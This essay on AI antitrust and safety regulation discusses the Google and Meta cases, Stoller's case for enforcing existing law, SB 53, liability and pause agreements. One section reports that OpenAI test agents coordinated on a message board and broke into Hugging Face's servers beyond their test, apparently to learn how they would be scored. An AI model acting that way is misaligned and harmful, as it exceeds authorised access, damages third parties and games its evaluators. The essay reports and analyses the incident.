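According to Mehta's opinion, OpenAI calculated that it had about 85% of the US chatbot market in December 2024, compared with 7% for Gemini and 3% for Anthropic's Claude. The opinion also cites Google's March 2025 estimate that ChatGPT handled 1.2 billion queries a day and Gemini 140 million.

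Mehta's view of competition among AI labs has held up well. Anthropic, the company with 3%, has since become one of OpenAI's main rivals without owning a search engine or a phone operating system. That would be hard to explain if Google's search monopoly were carrying over to AI quickly. But Anthropic's rise supports the judge's view slightly less than it seems to, because Google is Anthropic's investor and supplier and gains from its success. The government had wanted Google to report its investments, but Mehta refused to require it.

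Phones provide the more direct test because defaults have the most effect there. If Gemini gains users mainly on devices where Google pays for its placement, Stoller's warning will look right. If it gains equally among people who have to seek it out, that would suggest they like it.

His prediction of failure in search is still unresolved, but the appeal has brought the government closer to his position. Dayen had guessed that the Justice Department would not appeal, but it did. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that in July 2026 enforcers asked the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding and reverse the decision to allow payments. In Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, the states warn that Google would remain "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct."

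Google wants the whole verdict overturned. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reports the company's argument that competition on the merits never violates antitrust law. The two sides have asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. A win for Google would remove the basis for the remedies, including those that cover AI.

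### Two more attempts at a breakup

Stoller's consoling explanation for the search ruling was that Mehta might be an unusually bad judge. He named Leonie Brinkema as a better one. She was hearing a separate case in Virginia about Google's advertising technology, and in April 2025 she had found that Google illegally monopolized two markets for the software that places ads on websites.

On 2 September 2026, exactly a year after Mehta's decision, Brinkema also declined to break Google up. Google keeps both its ad exchange, where advertisers bid for space, and the software publishers use to manage that space. She adopted most of the conduct rules the two sides had proposed, according to PPC Land's *Judge spares Google's ad exchange and rewrites its auction rules instead* (2026). Vaheesan, who works for Open Markets and was not writing for BIG, complains in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts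 Into a Whimper* (2026) that two judges have now found Google liable and left it with its "dangerous competitive weapons". Because both judges reached the same result, the law on breakups is a likelier cause than one judge's timidity.

The FTC sued Meta in December 2020 to undo the company's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled against the FTC. He said the agency had to prove that Meta still held a monopoly and had not done so, because TikTok and YouTube now competed for the same users. The FTC has appealed. Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law* describes business groups urging the appeals court not to revive the case.

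| Case | Filed | Ruling on liability | Ruling on remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google search | October 2020 | August 2024, Google liable | September 2025, no breakup |
| Google advertising technology | January 2023 | April 2025, Google liable | September 2026, no breakup |
| Meta | December 2020 | November 2025, Meta not liable | None |

### The investigation of Microsoft

The FTC opened a broad investigation of Microsoft in late 2024, near the end of Khan's time as chair. It covers cloud computing, software licensing and AI, so it comes closer to Stoller's questions about who controls AI than any of the cases against Google or Meta. It has not produced a finding against the company. In September 2026, Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* listed the agencies' remaining monopolization trials as those against Amazon and Apple.

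Microsoft no longer has the exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models, which removes one obvious target for antitrust enforcers. The FTC could still examine whether Microsoft uses its office software to push customers towards its cloud or its AI assistant. It would need evidence from contracts, customers and internal emails, which it can compel in an investigation.

### Evidence and delay

Without the evidence from the search case, outsiders would know much less about Google's contract with Samsung or its refusal to work with OpenAI. Google executives testified that the Gemini app receives parts of Google's search features that outside customers of its cloud service cannot get. An antimonopolist would see a conflict of interest there, but Mehta found no legal or factual basis for forbidding Google to favour its own products.

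The public record is also incomplete. The published opinion leaves out the amounts Google pays Samsung for Gemini. Stoller complained on the podcast that Mehta had been reluctant to open the trial to the public, that news organisations had to press for documents, and that Google had escaped punishment for shredding other documents.

Delay is the larger problem for anyone who relies on antitrust to govern AI. At the pace of the search case, a complaint filed in December 2026 would lead to a finding in late 2030 and a remedy in late 2031, with appeals still to come. Even after a remedy takes effect, settling its details can take time. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that the parties were back before the trial court over a year after Mehta's decision, arguing about what it required. The Meta case points to another danger, that a company's rivals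 may grow enough during the litigation to defeat a complaint that was accurate when filed.

A lawsuit can still change a company's behaviour before the case ends. Weeks before the remedies trial, Google waived contract terms that limited three Android partners' freedom to install rival AI assistants, and its newer search contracts dropped several restrictions. A verdict also helps other plaintiffs. Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'* reports that publishers are relying on the government's win in its advertising case as they press for a trial of their own claims.

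In AI, challenging an investment might work better than bringing another long case about a dominant product. Mehta wrote that a breakup suits monopolies formed by mergers and acquisitions, and he contrasted Chrome with the Supreme Court's order that the chemical company du Pont sell its shares in General Motors, its customer. The stakes that cloud providers and Nvidia hold in AI labs are more like du Pont's shares than like Chrome, because an owner can sell shares without taking a product apart. But du Pont had held its stake for about thirty years when the government sued in 1949, and the Supreme Court did not order the sale until 1961.

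## Antitrust and existing law instead of AI safety regulation

On 9 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. Two days later BIG ran Stoller's response, later republished under a new title. *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (Stoller, 2026) accused AI executives of having "engineered a slow-motion panic" just before their companies sold shares to the public.

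Coxon's thread had by then drawn more than 110 million views and a front-page story in the Wall Street Journal. Lichtenberg (2026) writes in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that more senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023. Yglesias (2026) suggests in *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I* that Coxon drew more attention because most people assume anyone who really thought AI was dangerous would stop building it, and Coxon had stopped. OpenAI's agents had also broken into another company's servers in July.

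### The argument in steps

Stoller's case for existing law over AI safety regulation (rules aimed at severe harm from advanced models) runs roughly as follows:

1. Executives and staff at the leading labs warn that their own technology could end human civilisation.
2. The same people are about to get rich from stock market listings, although their companies probably lose money and compete fiercely with one another and with cheaper Chinese models.
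3. The companies are asking to set the rules that will govern them.
4. Existing laws already cover much of the harm these companies do, but officials don't enforce them against the powerful.
5. Officials who ignore old laws will ignore new ones too.
6. The country should therefore start by enforcing the laws it has.

Steps 1 and 2 come from the 11 September essay. The Lever, the news site that republished it, stated step 3 most plainly in an editor's note. Steps 4 to 6 come from a BIG post called "AI is an elite crime spree", which Belshaw quotes at length.

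Stoller mocks the people he calls "AI Doomers" and links them to the circle around Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted crypto billionaire. But his argument does not depend on AI being harmless, and he concedes that its capabilities are improving and that "some dangerous events have happened recently."

His main example for step 4 is the New York Times' copyright case. In the post Belshaw quotes, Stoller writes that unsealed documents show OpenAI admitting that it bypassed paywalls to collect articles, and a Microsoft director calling AI training the "largest theft of labor in human history". Stoller thinks this may have broken criminal copyright law and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The law is less settled than he implies. *Big AI to humanity* (Butterick, 2026) reports that the US government told a court in September that training on copyrighted works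 is fair use, which would make it legal. Butterick has a stake in the question, as a lawyer for plaintiffs in eight of the 142 American copyright cases against AI companies.

Stoller says he would not oppose new rules or agencies, but he considers them "besides the point". For enforcement, he points to state officials and private rights of action, which let injured people sue. David Sirota, The Lever's founder, credits him with observing that earlier liability laws limited risk (Sirota, 2026). In their September podcast episode, *What Do AI Giants Really Want?*, Dayen and Stoller (2026) say the industry lobbied to repeal and replace Colorado's AI law because it did not want to be liable for its products.

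Step 5 is a problem for step 6, because if the powerful can block enforcement of any law, they can block enforcement of existing ones too. Stoller partly concedes this when he says that using the law to put Sam Altman on trial sounds more utopian than "bots destroying the world". He quotes Attorney General Todd Blanche's announcement that the Justice Department leans strongly against suing AI companies. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, agrees with Stoller that the panic is a misdirection, but considers the deadlier problem to be that American public-interest regulators no longer function. That is a reason to favor rules that help even without a willing prosecutor, such as a duty to publish test results or protection for employees who report violations.

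### Who gains from the warnings

Several writers reached conclusions like Stoller's within days. Doctorow's *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses* (2026) argued that a halt to AI development would rescue labs whose customers can easily switch to a competitor. Barrett's *Making Sense of AI Dread?* (2026) complained that chief executives talk like passive witnesses to a danger that someone else should prevent. The timing had looked suspicious since June, when Anthropic, days after filing confidentially to go public, suggested that a slowdown might benefit the world. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted that critics had long called such statements "doom marketing".

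The most detailed reply is Scott Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). It cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent. The respondents are not employees protecting a share price, though people who worry about AI may be more likely to answer such a survey. Alexander also points to a 62-page transcript from October 2013 in which Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, discussed the risk before he had any job in technology. Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares by leaving.

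This is strong evidence that the fear came before the money. It doesn't show that a company will ask for the rules its fears imply, and Stoller has a better case there. A lab might try to capture its regulator either by seeking rules too expensive for small rivals to follow or by seeking mild rules that replace stricter ones.

The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* makes the first accusation, saying that a ten-person start-up could never comply with rules built for a company of Anthropic's size. California's main AI safety law, SB 53, doesn't fit that description because its heaviest duties fall only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

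There is more evidence for the second. In October 2026, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that the bill would have let the government block a model only by proving in court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, required no licence for outside evaluators, and overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. A company that drafts its own regulation and makes it hard to use is doing roughly what The Lever's headline describes. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* had already made a similar complaint from the safety side, arguing that if Amodei is right about how little time is left, asking for transparency first and binding rules later is a reckless bet.

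OpenAI's record is mixed too. According to the blogger Goryachev, it asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the July break-in. But Stan (2026) reports in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that OpenAI's president helps fund a super PAC (a political committee with no spending limit) that works to override state AI laws.

Safety advocates, however, are not the labs' lobbyists. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures, including those of Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark. The statement's timing is evidence against the idea that warnings of doom are a sales campaign for the labs.

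The sceptics' motives can also be questioned. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, reports that industry insiders and political groups were trying to keep AI unregulated by promoting the claim that safety warnings are a paid influence operation.

Even a proven motive would not settle whether a warning is true. Suppose a company would warn of catastrophe whether or not the danger was real. Its warning is then no evidence of danger, but it is no evidence of safety either, and a careful listener's estimate should stay where it was. In terms of odds:

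odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of the warning if it is not)

For that company the fraction is 1. Coxon's warning counts for more because he lost something by making it, though that shows only that he believed it. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, Karpf (2026) accepts that the insiders are sincere but sees no reason to believe them. Finding out whether they are right requires looking at what the systems do.

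### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. KQED reports that the models were told to attack targets inside the test, but that nobody had told them to leave it and break into another company. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found a shared message board, and 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI would score the test.

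According to *The Courtesy Regime*, from the newsletter Harmonious Discourse, Hugging Face caught the intruders itself and published a notice on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI identified its own models five days later.

Antitrust would be almost no help here, because breaking up a cloud provider would not have kept the agents in their test. Stoller's case therefore depends on the rest of existing law. A human who did the same thing could go to prison under the hacking statute, but it punishes *intentional* access without permission. A prosecutor would have to prove that somebody at OpenAI meant the agents to enter Hugging Face's servers, and the published facts suggest that nobody did.

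Negligence is a better fit, because a plaintiff needs to show only that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care and that harm was foreseeable. California made this argument when it sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. In the Yale Journal on Regulation, Ramakrishnan also examines strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Courts have traditionally applied that rule to activities such as blasting with explosives. If they extended it to testing AI agents that can hack, a plaintiff would not have to prove what OpenAI's engineers should have done.

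Plaintiffs can also use existing law before harm occurs. On 12 November Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reports that they rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' own leaders on the danger. The suit thus uses warnings that Stoller distrusts as evidence against the people who gave them. It faces an early obstacle, though, because private plaintiffs under California's unfair competition law must show that they have lost money or property, and a future catastrophe has not yet caused such a loss. The state's attorney general does not have to show one.

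SB 53 tries to reach the risk earlier. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill lists its main duties:

- A large developer must publish a plan for managing severe risks and follow it.
- Before releasing a new frontier model, a developer must publish a report on it.
- A large developer must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, normally every three months.
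- The state must run a system for reporting critical safety incidents.

The law also protects employees who report violations and bars large developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains.

The internal-use summaries matter most for a case like this because the break-in happened during testing, and the law requires developers to publish a report only at release. It did not require OpenAI to keep its agents contained. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) says the law "merely provides disclosure of intentions". An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required audits and barred some releases, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

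The reporting duty failed its first big test. According to Mission Local, a state emergency official told a hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Lawmakers had narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. Loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone, and the July break-in had only compromised servers. Lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) found it "far from clear" whether SB 53 or similar laws in New York and Illinois would require a report. OpenAI did notify the European Union's AI regulators, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*.

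Stoller could fairly say that the new safety law added little here, while existing liability law led to a lawsuit. But California could sue within four months largely because OpenAI and outside investigators had chosen to publish what happened. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Hugging Face might have known only that an unidentified agent had broken in. A plaintiff needs to know whom to sue, and a reporting law with a lower threshold would provide that information.

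### Preemption and the states

Anyone who shares Stoller's faith in state enforcers has a strong reason to oppose preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Depending on its wording, a federal statute could remove both the state safety rules he thinks are irrelevant and the state liability law he relies on.

Congress has so far refused to block state AI laws. In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strike a moratorium on them from a budget bill (Alvarez, 2025). President Trump warned states in December not to regulate AI, but six months later they were "increasingly doing just that", according to Levy's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC has contested every federal attempt since. EPIC is right about presidents, since an executive order alone can't repeal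 a state statute.

Preemption of state AI laws has opponents in both parties. A bipartisan group of fourteen Texas state senators asked their US senators to resist it, according to *The Bipartisan State Hatred of Trump's AI Preemption Push* in Boondoggle, a newsletter separate from BIG. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) notes that a Republican, Marsha Blackburn, led the fight against the Senate moratorium. The companies' best argument, that fifty different laws are costly to follow, justifies a common reporting form more easily than a ban on state lawsuits.

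### Harm that nobody can repair

Liability works by making a company pay for the damage it does, so it deters only up to the point where the company runs out of money. Take an invented lab worth $1 trillion whose next model has a 1% chance of causing $50 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $500 billion. But the lab can lose no more than it has, so its expected loss from lawsuits is at most $10 billion:

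expected harm = 1% × $50 trillion = $500 billion

expected liability = 1% × $1 trillion = $10 billion

A $50 billion safeguard that removed the risk would be well worth the price to the public, but the lab would lose money by buying it. Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer would want to inspect the lab first. Damages for near misses would also help if they reflected how much harm could have occurred. Neither helps with extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. Anyone who thinks extinction has even a small chance of happening needs a rule that applies before the model runs, and Stoller's remedy doesn't seem to offer a substitute for one.

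Liability works better for the harms his podcast guests worry about, such as an automated system that wrongly rejects a job applicant. In such cases the victim survives, a court can put a dollar amount on the damage, and a company that keeps losing lawsuits has a reason to change.

### Competition and the race

Antimonopolists want more competition, but people who worry about severe risk from AI often blame competition for making labs careless. OpenAI's history supports that concern. Yglesias recalls that in 2015 Google was "really the only A.I. game in town" and treated AI as a low priority. Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI partly because they feared what Google might do with a monopoly, and their challenge to Google helped start the race that Coxon left.

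A monopoly would not necessarily be safe. Google was slow in 2015 partly because AI did not yet make much money, and a monopolist with a trillion dollars at stake might hurry too. Fewer outsiders would also be able to check its claims. A rule binding every lab is a better answer to racing, because it removes the advantage of skimping on safety. Liability can do some of this, since all the labs face the same courts, but a race leaves some labs close to bankruptcy, and those labs have little to lose from a lawsuit.

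### Whether the labs may agree to slow down

Amodei told interviewers in 2017 that he hoped competing AI organisations could cooperate on safety. He published his own call to slow frontier AI development the day after Stoller's essay appeared. OpenAI raised the antitrust question with Congress the same month.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act is an obstacle to safety agreements among AI labs. When competitors agree to limit output, judges treat the agreement like price-fixing and rule it illegal without asking whether it did any good. An agreement among the leading labs not to train models above a certain size would look a lot like a limit on output.

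Good intentions would not exempt a pause agreement between labs from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard the case of an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding because, it argued, cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous and said that question was for Congress. Labs that defended a pause by saying that racing is reckless would be making the same argument as the engineers.

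Antitrust law still allows AI labs to take some safety measures, alone or together. A lab may pause development on its own. Several labs may jointly ask the government for a binding rule, because the courts protect petitioning even by competitors with selfish aims. Agreements to share information about security flaws or to develop common tests would probably survive a legal challenge if they left each lab free to decide what to build. Labs would risk breaking the law if they agreed among themselves on how fast to develop AI.

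Antimonopolists have good reason to keep it that way. In *AI’s big beasts aren’t really scared of their products*, Doctorow writes that the American giants would love to stop fighting each other and be protected from China. A private pause could raise prices and entrench the current leaders, who could end it whenever they chose. If the danger justifies a slowdown, a public body can order one with published terms and an end date, without giving the labs a say over who may enter the market.

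### Using both

Safety rules and lawsuits can support each other. If a lab publishes a safety plan and ignores it, the plan becomes evidence in a negligence case. Legislators can then use documents from the lawsuit to see where the rules are too weak. The break-in has already shown that SB 53's reporting threshold is too weak. The maximum penalty under that California law is $1 million per violation, roughly what Anthropic earned every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so a large lab may worry more about damages than the fine.

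Some design choices would answer Stoller's objections. Congress could set a minimum standard that states may exceed, and state that compliance does not protect a company from lawsuits. It could reserve the heaviest duties for the largest developers. Legislation could also bar auditors from owning shares in the labs they inspect, which follows from Stoller's own principle that the law should prevent conflicts of interest. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, so it will have to decide which auditors are independent enough.

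Passing a strict AI bill is harder than drafting one. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* calls traditional safety concerns a "very junior partner" in the coalition against AI, behind environmental and labour groups with bigger lobbies. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the president to veto any strict bill from the new Congress.

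Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* (2026) uses Stoller's suspicion of the stock listings as a reason for safety regulation. Companies that sell shares must tell investors about serious risks. The article argues that if one of those risks is a catastrophe for humanity, no sale should go ahead until a public authority has the power to evaluate the danger and stop deployment. Congress had not created such an authority when Anthropic's shares began trading five weeks later.
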